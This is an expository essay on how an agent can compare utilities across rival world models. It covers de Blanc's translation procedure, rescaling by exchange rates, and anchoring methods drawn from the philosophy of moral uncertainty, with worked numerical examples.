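# Normalizing and comparing utilities defined in rival world models

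## Why utilities from two world models have no common unit

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible situation, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This works well when the agent is unsure only about which situation it is in. If it is also unsure what kinds of situation there are, it has two accounts of what the world consists of and a separate utility function for each. The two functions share no unit, so their average depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for each. Normalizing the functions means putting them on one scale. Most known methods come from two related problems, comparing the welfare of different people and choosing between moral theories under uncertainty.

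### States, utilities and what the numbers mean

A world model, often called an "ontology" in the literature, is an account of what the world consists of and how it responds to actions. Its state space is the set of situations it can describe. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function can take a description of moving atoms and return a number. Then the agent comes to think that a quantum description is more accurate. Atoms are not fundamental in that description, and the new model may not refer to them at all, which would leave the old function without an input.

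The same thing can happen without any new physics. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) includes an example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. This function yields numbers only if the agent can recognize John Smith and his health in the model it has learned.

Suppose the agent does have a usable utility function for each model. If it built the second by translating the first, as de Blanc proposes, the second keeps the first's unit. If it arrived at the two separately, it still has to work out how their units compare, which depends on what a utility number means.

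The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility. The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Give 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to lug around, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Now change the three numbers to 8, 4 and 2. The outcomes stand in the same order as before, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, so the advice flips.

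The numbers therefore convey the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The location of the zero and the size of the unit don't matter. If we double the first set of numbers and add 3, the two acts come to 13 and 11, with the umbrella still ahead. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves every preference the function represents unchanged. Carr states in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that two functions carry the same information exactly when some positive affine transformation turns one into the other.

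The choice of unit doesn't matter for a single utility function, but it can change the result when two functions are combined in a weighted average. Scott Garrabrant gave an example in reply to a forum question by Chris_Leong (2019), *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, and under the second, the human life is worth a million times more. If the human life is set at 1 under both hypotheses, averaging makes a human worth about two chickens. If the chicken's life is set at 1 instead, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens. The credences and the preferences under each hypothesis are the same in both calculations, but the choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of about 250,000. Another commenter suggested asking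 how much money one would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Garrabrant answered that this just normalizes on the dollar, which is another choice of unit.

### From states to policies

Two utility functions need a common domain before they can have a common unit. A utility function on arrangements of atoms and one on quantum states take different inputs, so they cannot be added as they stand.

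Rival world models share the agent's inputs and outputs. In de Blanc's formal setting, a model consists of hidden states, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The states differ from model to model, but the possible actions and sensor readings stay the same because de Blanc treats them as fixed by the agent's construction. A policy is a rule that says what to do after each possible observation, so an agent can write one using only those actions and readings. For example, "Turn up the heater whenever the thermometer reads below 20" is a policy whether the room consists of little hard atoms or of quantum fields.

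Given a policy $\pi$, each model $i$ yields probabilities for its own states, and with them an expected utility:

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S_i} P_i(s \mid \pi)\,U_i(s).$$

Summing over the model's own state space $S_i$ gives one number, $V_i(\pi)$, for each policy $\pi$. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are therefore both functions on the set of policies. If the agent has credence $p_i$ in each model (its probability that the model is correct), the weighted sum $p_1V_1(\pi) + p_2V_2(\pi)$ is at least well-formed.

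Stuart Armstrong uses this construction in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill about agents unsure of their own utility function. Armstrong compares the candidate functions over the set of deterministic policies because, he reasons, policies are what the agent really controls. A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities*, formalizes this. Each policy induces a probability distribution over histories (sequences of observations and actions), so any utility function on histories determines a function on policies, and this mapping is linear.

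The map from utility functions on worlds to utility functions on policies can lose information. In Armstrong's example, an agent has two actions, one leading to a single known world and the other to a complicated probability distribution over many worlds. A utility function on worlds assigns a separate value to each world, but the agent's choice depends only on the value of the known world and the expected value of the distribution. Two functions that assign very different values to individual worlds can therefore be the same function on policies. The lost information doesn't affect the agent's choice, since the agent could never have acted on the difference.

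Armstrong's agent has one model of how histories come about, but an agent with rival world models has several. Armstrong counts two policies as the same if they differ only in situations that never arise. This rule needs a small change for rival models, because an observation may be impossible in one and common in another. The agent should treat two policies as the same only if they coincide under every model to which it gives some credence.

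An agent could avoid this problem by assigning utility directly to observations, an option de Blanc considers. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the values it receives on a reward channel. The possible observations stay the same through every change of model, so one utility function with one unit covers them all. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The reduction to policies relies less on the shared observations, because the agent conditions its actions on them but still assigns utility to states.

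Treating the two models as parts of one bigger model does not supply a common unit either. De Blanc separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state within a model, and suggests that one might drop the distinction by writing down a single model with utilities for only some of its states. To extend the utility function to the remaining states, the agent would have to decide how a gap between two states in one part compares with a gap between two states in the other, which requires the same missing unit. The reduction from states to policies does not provide it, because the map is linear, so multiplying $U_2$ by 100 also multiplies $V_2$ by 100.

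### Four policies and two models

Suppose an agent has a small model, in which its actions can affect little, and a large model, in which they can affect a great deal. It has calculated the expected utility of policies A, B, C and D in each. The last column shows the large model's expected utilities divided by 100, which represent the same preferences.

| Policy | Small model | Large model | Large model, divided by 100 |
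|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 900 | 9 |

Policy B does as well as A in the small model and better in the large one, and the same is true of D compared with C. No rescaling changes this, so the agent should choose B or D whatever the units are.

Between those two the models conflict. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in the small model and $1-p$ its credence in the large one. On the raw numbers B is worth $10p + 100(1-p)$ and D is worth $900(1-p)$. B wins when

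$$10p > 800(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{800}{810} \approx 0.988.$$

So an agent 98% sure of the small model should still follow the large one. If we use the last column instead of the raw numbers, the condition becomes $10p > 8(1-p)$ and the threshold falls to $8/18$, about 0.444. An agent who thinks the two models are equally likely should now choose B.

Dividing by 100 is an arbitrary choice. If we multiply the large model's utilities by any positive $k$ instead, B has the highest credence-weighted sum when the odds on the small model, $p/(1-p)$, exceed $80k$. Since $k$ can be any positive number, we can choose it to favor either B or D at any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Until something fixes $k$, maximizing the credence-weighted sum rules out A and C but doesn't decide between B and D.

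The agent can't compare utilities across the models just by using the numbers it wrote down, because it wrote each column while considering one model by itself, and nothing constrained the unit. The models' labels can also be a little misleading. The large model may well be large in what it contains, but we can't tell from the columns whether it has larger stakes, meaning a bigger difference in utility between the options. We can only compare differences within a model. In the large model, for example, the step from B to D is eight times the step from A to B, whatever the unit.

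Adding a constant to one model's utilities does not change the ranking of policies, provided that the choice of policy does not alter the agent's credence in the models. If we add 1,000 to every entry in the large model's column, each policy gains the same $1000(1-p)$. If picking D were evidence for the large model, however, the added constant would count for more under D than under B, and the zero point would matter. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) makes the corresponding assumption for moral theories, that credence in options is independent of credence in theories. Under this assumption, we still need only the exchange rate $k$, the number of units of one function that count as one unit of the other.

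Changing $k$ has the same effect on choices as changing the odds. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in the small model has odds of 9 to 1 and chooses D on the raw numbers. After dividing the large model's column by 100, it chooses B, as would an agent with odds of 900 to 1 on the raw numbers. The post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* makes the general point with two donors. One thinks that research on AI alignment has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The other puts the chance at 0.001% and the value at 100 trillion lives. Both calculate an expected value of a billion lives, so they fund the same things, and nobody could tell from their donations who holds which view.

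*Ontology identification* describes an imagined machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers specify diamond in terms of classical atoms, but the universe turns out to consist of something else. Giving probability zero to every universe made of quarks would produce the same behaviour as giving all such universes one constant utility. In the four-policy example, this corresponds to the limiting case where $k$ shrinks towards zero. The agent still considers the large model quite likely but acts as if it had ruled it out. A careless choice of unit can have this effect without changing the agent's beliefs, so the unit should be chosen deliberately.

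### The same gap between moral theories

Philosophers have studied a problem of almost the same form, called moral uncertainty, in which a person knows the relevant facts but is uncertain about values. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she doesn't know what she ought to do because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

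The leading proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To apply the proposal, one multiplies the choice-worthiness each theory assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total. If only the ratios of differences between a theory's values are meaningful, then, as with utilities, multiplying all the values by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each represents the theory equally well.

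So the proposal requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare value differences across theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless the agent kills one. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to utilitarianism and to a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. What the agent should do then depends on whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition is according to the other theory. Some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, hold that no such comparison is possible. Carr likens the attempt to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius, but is optimistic that a solution exists.

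Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a pair of theories that look easier to compare, since both deal in wellbeing. Average utilitarianism forbids halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population, but total utilitarianism requires it because total wellbeing doubles. Neither theory determines whether wrongly making this trade would be worse than wrongly refusing it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalizing a statistic of each theory's scores, such as the variance. They also note that only differences in choice-worthiness need comparing, not absolute levels, which fits the four-policy example, where constants were harmless.

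Much of this carries over to world models, with policies in the role of options. The important difference is that rival moral theories value the same outcomes differently, while rival world models differ over which outcomes exist. Carr writes expected choice-worthiness as a sum over pairs of a state and a theory, where every theory evaluates the same states, and MacAskill and colleagues generally assume that the facts are certain. With rival world models, there is no common list of states to put into Carr's sum, and a method that starts by picking two outcomes described by both models may have none available. Methods that use only the numbers assigned to options transfer more easily.

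The agent with two world models is better off in another respect. A utilitarian and a Kantian may have no shared concern from which to build a unit, but the agent with the thermostat has cared about the warmth of a room all along and is unsure only what warmth consists of. It would be odd if two degrees of warmth mattered a hundred times more because heat turned out to be a quantum phenomenon. If both models can describe what the agent cared about, there is some reason to think that one exchange rate is right and the others are wrong. That reason is much weaker when the large model is large because it contains things that the small one cannot describe at all.

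## Translating a utility function from one world model into another

An agent can avoid the problem of the missing unit by building its new utility function from its old one. If it can match each state of the new model to a state of the old model, or to a mixture of several, it can give the new state the utility of its match. Finding these matches is the hard part. De Blanc devised a procedure that looks for them using only the structure of the two models.

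### Matching two models by their behaviour

The procedure works on the models introduced earlier, which have different hidden states but the same actions and sensor readings. It also requires a finite number of states.

A model with $n$ states consists of an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and one output matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$, and column $j$ of $A$ gives the probability of each reading in that state. Subscript 0 marks the old model, and subscript 1 marks the new one.

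The match is a matrix $\phi$ with one column for each new state. Each column is a probability distribution over old states, so $\phi$ can send a new state to a single old state or divide it among several. De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models differ only in their labels, $\phi$ should relabel the states, and if they also differ slightly in structure, $\phi$ should be close to a relabelling.

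The procedure also uses a second matrix that maps old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, but it need not be a true inverse, so we'll call it $\psi$. The two maps fit well when each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state with $\phi$, taking an action in the old model, and translating the result back with $\psi$ should give roughly the same probabilities as taking that action in the new model, so $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The sensor readings should also agree, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same conditions apply with the models swapped.

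The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$ that it is meant to approximate:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal, and infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to something that $P$ allows. For a pair of matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The procedure then chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimize

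$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, so the matrix sizes don't match. The condition used here comes from the surrounding text.

The utilities play no part in the search. They come in only at the end, when the agent values each new state $s$ at

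$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t),$$

where $t$ runs over the old states. In practice, de Blanc suggests, a programmer could write a utility function for one concrete model and have it translated into every other model the agent might come to believe, before anyone turns the agent on.

### From four cells to five

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. Its sensors distinguish the left end, the right end and everywhere else. The agent wants to stand at the right end, and then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

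A hill-climbing program, which starts from random matrices and keeps any small change that improves the fit, found several local optima. These are pairs of maps that no small change improves, though a better pair may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs produced the match below. The last column shows the result when the four old cells have utilities 0, 3, 6 and 10, which are more varied than in the original test.

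| New cell | Matching old cells | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with weight 0.503, 3 with weight 0.496 | about 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 10 |

With the original goal, the right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0. De Blanc had judged this the most plausible answer in advance, and considered standing one step short of the right end a distant second. The test was easy because the single goal cell has a unique sensor reading in both models.

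The fit is much worse in the middle. In the new model, a step left from the middle cell always leads to cell 2. Going through the old model instead, $\phi$ splits the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3, the step left moves these to old cells 1 and 2, and $\psi$ puts a probability of only about 0.355 on new cell 2. Even without a step, translating the middle cell to the old model and back returns it to itself with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc describes the round trips in both directions as close to the identity. This is fair for the old cells, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but it overstates the fit for the new middle cell.

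### Why a translated function keeps its unit

The middle cell's 4.5 is a weighted average of 3 and 6. Every translated utility is an average of this kind, because the weights in each column of $\phi$ are never negative and add up to 1. It follows that

$$\min_t U_0(t) \;\le\; U_1(s) \;\le\; \max_t U_0(t) \quad \text{for every new state } s.$$

No state in the new model can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst one. The translated utilities also use the same unit as the old ones, so if we double all the old utilities and add 3, the translated ones double and go up by 3. The agent can therefore add up credence-weighted utilities across the two models without normalizing them first.

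A policy's expected utility is an average over states, so it also stays within the old range. Translation can still raise the stakes between two policies, because two that had equal expected utility in the old model might lead to the best and worst states in the new one. But the stakes can never exceed the utility gap between the old model's best and worst states.

In the four-policy example, suppose the states of the small model have utilities between 0 and 10, and the agent got its utilities for the large model by translating these. Then the large model's column can't run from 0 to 900, and we can keep its preferences only by multiplying the column by some $k$ of at most 1/90. B beats D when the odds on the small model exceed $80k$, which is at most 8/9, so any agent with a credence above about 0.47 in the small model should choose B.

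The result depends on which model the agent started from. Suppose it began with the large model, where utilities range from 0 to 900, and translated that utility function into the small one. The small model's gap of 10 can then be worth at most 900 of the large model's units, which makes $k$ at least 1/90. This still allows the large model's stakes to be as large as they were on the raw numbers. An agent that has held one model all along has a clear starting point, but one that arrived at both functions separately would have to justify treating either as the original.

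Translation can also make the stakes too small. Suppose a poor search returned a $\phi$ that spreads every new state evenly over the four old cells. Every new state would then be worth 4.75, and the new model would have no influence on the agent's choices, however much credence the agent gave it. A vague match has the same effect as a very small exchange rate, and inspecting the agent's credences would not reveal it.

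### Whether value should carry over at all

The arithmetic rests on the assumption that an old state's value should pass to whatever replaces it in the new model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this by arguing that if something turns out to consist of certain parts, those parts should take over its role in the utility function unless there is a particular reason against it. In its example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital favours the response that warmth is real and made of moving particles, so they can go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter. The alternative is to conclude that warmth does not exist and that nothing of the kind matters.

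Arbital's argument for carrying the value over rests on the concerns the agent already has, and on how odd it would be to end up indifferent to everything. Arbital doesn't claim that rationality requires carrying it over. An agent that has dropped all concern for warmth is just as consistent as one that values particle motion, so a confused agent that wants only consistency could become either one.

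The default also has problems when one old concept splits into several. If people had always treated the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as the same thing, they would have to decide whether to value both kinds as they had valued warmth. A forum discussion of de Blanc's paper gives another example, an agent that maximizes pleasure over time. Under the theory of relativity, time in the old model could mean time on a clock at rest or time on each person's own clock. The two are almost the same at everyday speeds, but depending on which one the translation uses, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

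This kind of ambiguity can be built into the models themselves. For example, two sealed rooms might look and behave alike, even though the agent values one at 10 and the other at 0. A map that swaps the rooms fits exactly as well as one that doesn't, because the procedure ignores utilities and labels. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends a conservative mix when a preference can be extended in several ways. Mixing competing translations requires no new unit. An average of several maps $\phi$ is another matrix whose columns add up to 1, so the averaged utilities stay inside the old range. But if the two maps had equal weight, each room would get 5, and the preference for one room over the other would be lost.

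### Objections to the procedure

One forum reader of the paper thought that any specific algorithm was premature because choosing an ontology involves so many philosophical problems. Another asked why the fit should use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of its two arguments. The procedure compares the models in both directions, but in each term a model's own probabilities still serve as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation.

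The choice of measure matters when a state in the new model produces a sensor reading that is impossible under the old model. $A_0\phi$ then gives that reading zero probability for every map $\phi$, so the total divergence is always infinite and the procedure can't rank the maps. An old model that gave every reading at least a tiny probability would avoid this.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a symmetric distance between the states of two different decision processes, with bounds on how well a policy transfers from one to the other. This distance can't be used directly to translate a utility function, because distances of this family compare rewards as well as transitions, and an agent that already had rewards for both models on one scale wouldn't need a translation.

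A third forum reader doubted that the agent should have to search for a map, because the evidence that leads it to adopt a new model will usually suggest the map too. Special relativity, for example, came with both a new limit on velocities and rules for combining them. This seems right for most scientific discoveries, and it would remove much of the worry about local optima.

The same reader's larger complaint was that composing a utility function with a map can give a crude result. Suppose the agent thinks it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of a position is its number. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If the map divides by ten and rounds down, the new utility function is a staircase. The agent is indifferent between positions 10 and 19 but gains a whole unit by moving from 19 to 20. A stochastic map can soften the steps, as it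 does for the middle cell of the corridor, but the procedure doesn't require this.

The proposed remedy starts with a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. The agent then picks the most probable function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old utility. The straight line $y/10 - 0.45$, where $y$ is the new position, meets this condition. It runs from −0.45 to 9.45, slightly outside the old range of 0 to 9. Fixing only the averages therefore doesn't keep utilities within the old bounds. A prior that favoured smoothness and simplicity less strongly could allow very large differences within a group, and the prior would then partly determine the scale of the utilities.

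A reply to a post about what happens when translation fails raised the most basic objection, that an agent whose prior and utility function are both written in one ontology never has to abandon that ontology. If its observations fit badly, it either grows increasingly confused or models them with the concepts it already has. In both cases its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers had in mind. Such an agent has only one utility function, so it never needs to convert utilities from one scale to another. But the comparison still has to be made earlier, when its designers assign comparable utilities to every hypothesis it can express.

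### Stricter conditions for a translation

*ASPECT* (2026), on transferring learned behaviour between tasks, requires an exact fit rather than an approximate one. It counts two tasks as analogous if some map from the new task's states to the old task's states preserves rewards and transitions exactly. Such a map carries the old task's unit over to the new task unchanged. The old and new corridors differ by only one cell, yet no exact map exists from the new one to the old one. The map would have to send the new left end to the old left end, since only there does a step left change nothing. Following the steps to the right, new cells 2, 3 and 4 must go to old cells 2, 3 and 4, and new cell 5 must also go to old cell 4. But a step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, which maps to old cell 4, while a step left from old cell 4 leads to old cell 3, so the transitions don't match.

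*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) allows for error when mapping a detailed causal model to a coarser one. It measures that error as the largest gap between two routes to the same prediction. De Blanc's detours involve similar gaps, but he adds them all up.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a concept in one model can be expressed in another. Suppose an old and a new model make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable (an unobserved quantity used to explain observations) that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Then the old model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's variable if and only if either part alone determines the old variable's value.

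If each part determines the old variable, that information is common to both parts, so the new variable, which accounts for everything they have in common, must contain it. Conversely, the new model might use either part itself as its variable. A translation that works in every case must work for both of these choices, so each part must determine the old variable.

Temperature in a gas at equilibrium nearly meets the conditions. It can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent. Suppose the agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature adopts a new model of physics. If the new model makes the same predictions as the old one about two such chunks and fully explains what they share, its variables nearly determine the temperature, and the agent can calculate its old utilities from that. The models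 may still disagree about other observations, which matters because evidence could never distinguish models that agreed about everything.

The result also holds approximately, with the leftover uncertainty measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, knowing a coin's bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails is the majority in a batch of 1,000 flips. Having few leftover bits limits the uncertainty about the translated concept, but the utility at risk also depends on the gaps between the old utilities. Many concepts will not meet the conditions, since Wentworth and Lorell note that a variable of this kind does not always exist. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the result as a first answer to whether models with identical predictions must have translatable variables, alongside Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", which approaches the question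 through probability.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation between sets of features. A person values a course of events by adding up the values of its features, each weighted by how strongly it is present. If some linear function recovers the person's feature strengths from another model's features, the second model can represent the person's values exactly. Unlike the entries of $\phi$, the function's coefficients may be negative or greater than 1. Each course of events still keeps its total value because both feature sets describe the same courses of events, whereas rival world models often describe different ones.

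### When the new model has more to value

All these methods carry over values from the old utility function. When the agent thinks the new model contains more of what it cares about, or something worth caring about that the old model left out, it has to extend its utility function by assigning values that can't be obtained by averaging old ones.

Suppose the agent in the corridor valued distance from the left end, so that the four old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Translation gives the five new cells 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But if the corridor is really one cell longer than the agent thought, the agent may well want to use 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the corridor is the same length as before but divided into five cells, each step should be worth 0.75 and the right end still 3. The old utilities don't determine which of these is right, because in the four-cell model the right end was always exactly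 three steps from the left. To choose between them, the agent has to know whether it valued the end of the corridor or the distance, and what exchange rate to use between the length of a new step and an old one.

Economists who study growing awareness make a similar distinction for probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates refining events a person could already describe from adding states the person had never considered. Under Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's rule of reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same as awareness grows. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Similarly, an agent can preserve every utility difference between old states and still have no value for a new one.

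A learning agent can sometimes fill in missing values from experience. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) gives newly encountered states uninformative starting values, which training then improves. This works because the agent keeps receiving rewards in the same unit. An agent whose utilities are about the world rather than a reward signal receives no such correction.

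Lang and Forré describe a case where the available evidence doesn't determine the value of a new feature. A person evaluates blocks of computer code but never notices the security vulnerability in one of them, so their feedback is compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one block whose vulnerability the person does notice is enough to determine the value. In this case somebody can still supply the missing judgement on the same scale as the others.

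For the agent with a small and a large model, the choice between translating its utility function and extending it can make a large difference. Suppose the small model has room for at most a thousand happy people and the large one for a trillion. Translation would value the trillion at no more than the small model's best state, so a bounded utility function would stay bounded. An agent that thinks every additional happy person matters as much as the last will reject this and extend its function, perhaps linearly, which makes the large model's best state a billion times better than the small model's. The original utilities are equally compatible with a function that flattens out soon after a thousand people. If a thousand people count as the same outcome in both models, that fixes the unit for populations up to a thousand, but the value of larger populations still depends on how the agent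 extends the function.

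## Setting the scale by outcomes that both models contain

To translate a utility function, an agent has to match every state of the new model. If it already has a utility function for each model and only needs to put them on a common scale, matching two outcomes is enough. The agent picks two outcomes that both models contain, stipulates that the difference in value between them is the same in both models, and rescales one function to make this true. We'll call this pair of outcomes an anchor. Most proposals for choosing anchors come from work on moral uncertainty, where two moral theories must share the pair.

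### Solving for the exchange rate

Let $a$ and $b$ be outcomes that occur in both models, with $a$ better than $b$ in each. The agent wants a number $k$ that makes the two gaps equal once it has multiplied $U_2$ by $k$:

$$U_1(a) - U_1(b) = k\,[\,U_2(a) - U_2(b)\,], \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{U_1(a) - U_1(b)}{U_2(a) - U_2(b)}.$$

Suppose the agent with the small and large models has a sick friend, whose recovery is worth 2 units in the small model and 5 in the large one. Anchoring on the recovery makes $k$ equal to 0.4. In the four-policy example, B beats D when the odds on the small model exceed $80k$, so the agent should choose B if its credence in the small model is above about 0.97. But suppose the agent also has a garden, and saving it from drought is worth 2 units in the small model and 50 in the large one. Anchoring on the garden makes $k$ equal to 0.04 and lowers the threshold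 to about 0.76. An agent 90% sure of the small model should therefore choose D if it anchors on the friend and B if it anchors on the garden. No single $k$ can make the two models agree on the value of both outcomes, because the outcomes are worth the same in the small model, but saving the garden is worth ten times as much as the friend's recovery in the large one.

The corridor agent had this kind of choice when its four cells became five. It could anchor its scale on either a single step or the two ends of the corridor.

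### What could make an anchor correct

Jacob Ross suggested setting the scale with any two options that we know to differ in value by the same amount according to both theories, but this doesn't tell us how we could know that. Andrew Sepielli proposed a test that uses three outcomes, A, B and C, which both theories rank in that order. If the gap from A to B is, say, three times the gap from B to C according to both theories, his test treats each gap as the same size in both.

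The test gives contradictory results. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, applies it to total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. If three worlds each contain one person, whose happiness is 10, 4 or 2, the first gap is three times the second on both theories, so the test gives each world the same value on both. If each world instead contains two people at the same level, the ratio is still three on both theories, so the test again equates the values. But the totals have doubled to 20, 8 and 4 while the averages are still 10, 4 and 2, so no single exchange rate between the theories can equate the values in both cases.

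MacAskill and colleagues found the same fault using prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who have less. Their version values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if saved. Both prioritarianism and utilitarianism count saving both rather than one as an improvement equal to saving one rather than neither, so this case passes the test. Saving Annie is worth 9 to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to the prioritarian. If the two are 64 instead, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value falls to about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units or about 16.5, depending on their age. Sepielli later gave up the test. It could hardly have worked, because a ratio of gaps is the same whatever unit we use and so cannot determine the unit.

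Christian Tarsney proposes setting the scale by a source of value that both theories share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, then, other things being equal, beauty should have the same value in both. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with three theories. The first values a unit of pleasure as much as a unit of knowledge, the second values a unit of knowledge as much as a unit of beauty, and the third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If every shared source has the same value in each theory, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring such an agent to have some belief that explains why pleasure is worth more in one theory than in another. MacAskill and colleagues object that the agent may have no such belief, so the requirement assumes what a sceptic about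 comparisons denies.

The same thing can go wrong with three world models. If $k_{ij}$ converts units of model $j$ into units of model $i$, the rates have to satisfy

$$k_{12}\,k_{23}\,k_{31} = 1,$$

and an agent that picks a separate anchor for each pair of models has no guarantee of this.

Anchoring looks most convincing when one theory is the other with something added. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures, and suppose that an animal's life has half the value of a human's. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 under both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 under the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 under the other. It seems natural to hold the value of the humans fixed, because the theories differ only about the animals.

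Rival world models often share some outcomes. The small model might contain one inhabited planet, and the large model the same planet and many others. Distant planets don't change what a life on the shared planet is like, so such a life is an obvious anchor if its value doesn't depend on what else exists. It is a less obvious anchor if the agent cares about average happiness, because a life on the shared planet then matters less the more people there are elsewhere.

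### Average and total utilitarianism

Average and total utilitarianism rank all outcomes the same way when the population size is fixed, so any two worlds with the same number of people could serve as an anchor. If that number is $n$, the gap between the two worlds' total happiness is $n$ times the gap between their average happiness, so one unit of average happiness has to count as $n$ units of total happiness.

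The choice of $n$ can decide almost everything. Hedden's example is a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from $x$ to $x/2$. Total happiness would go up by $6 \times 10^9\,x$. The average would go down by $x/2$, which counts as $nx/2$ units of total happiness. An agent with credence $p$ in average utilitarianism should reject the policy when

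$$p\,\frac{nx}{2} > (1-p)\,6 \times 10^9\,x, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1.2 \times 10^{10}}{n}.$$

| Population of the matched worlds | Odds on average utilitarianism needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion to 1 |
| 6 billion | 2 to 1 |
| 24 billion | 1 to 2 |
| $10^{100}$ | about 1 to $10^{90}$ |

If we match the theories at one-person worlds, the agent must be more than 99.9999999916% sure of average utilitarianism to reject the policy, so it follows total utilitarianism in almost every real choice about population. If we match them at worlds of $10^{100}$ people, the agent follows average utilitarianism even when it is almost certain that the theory is false.

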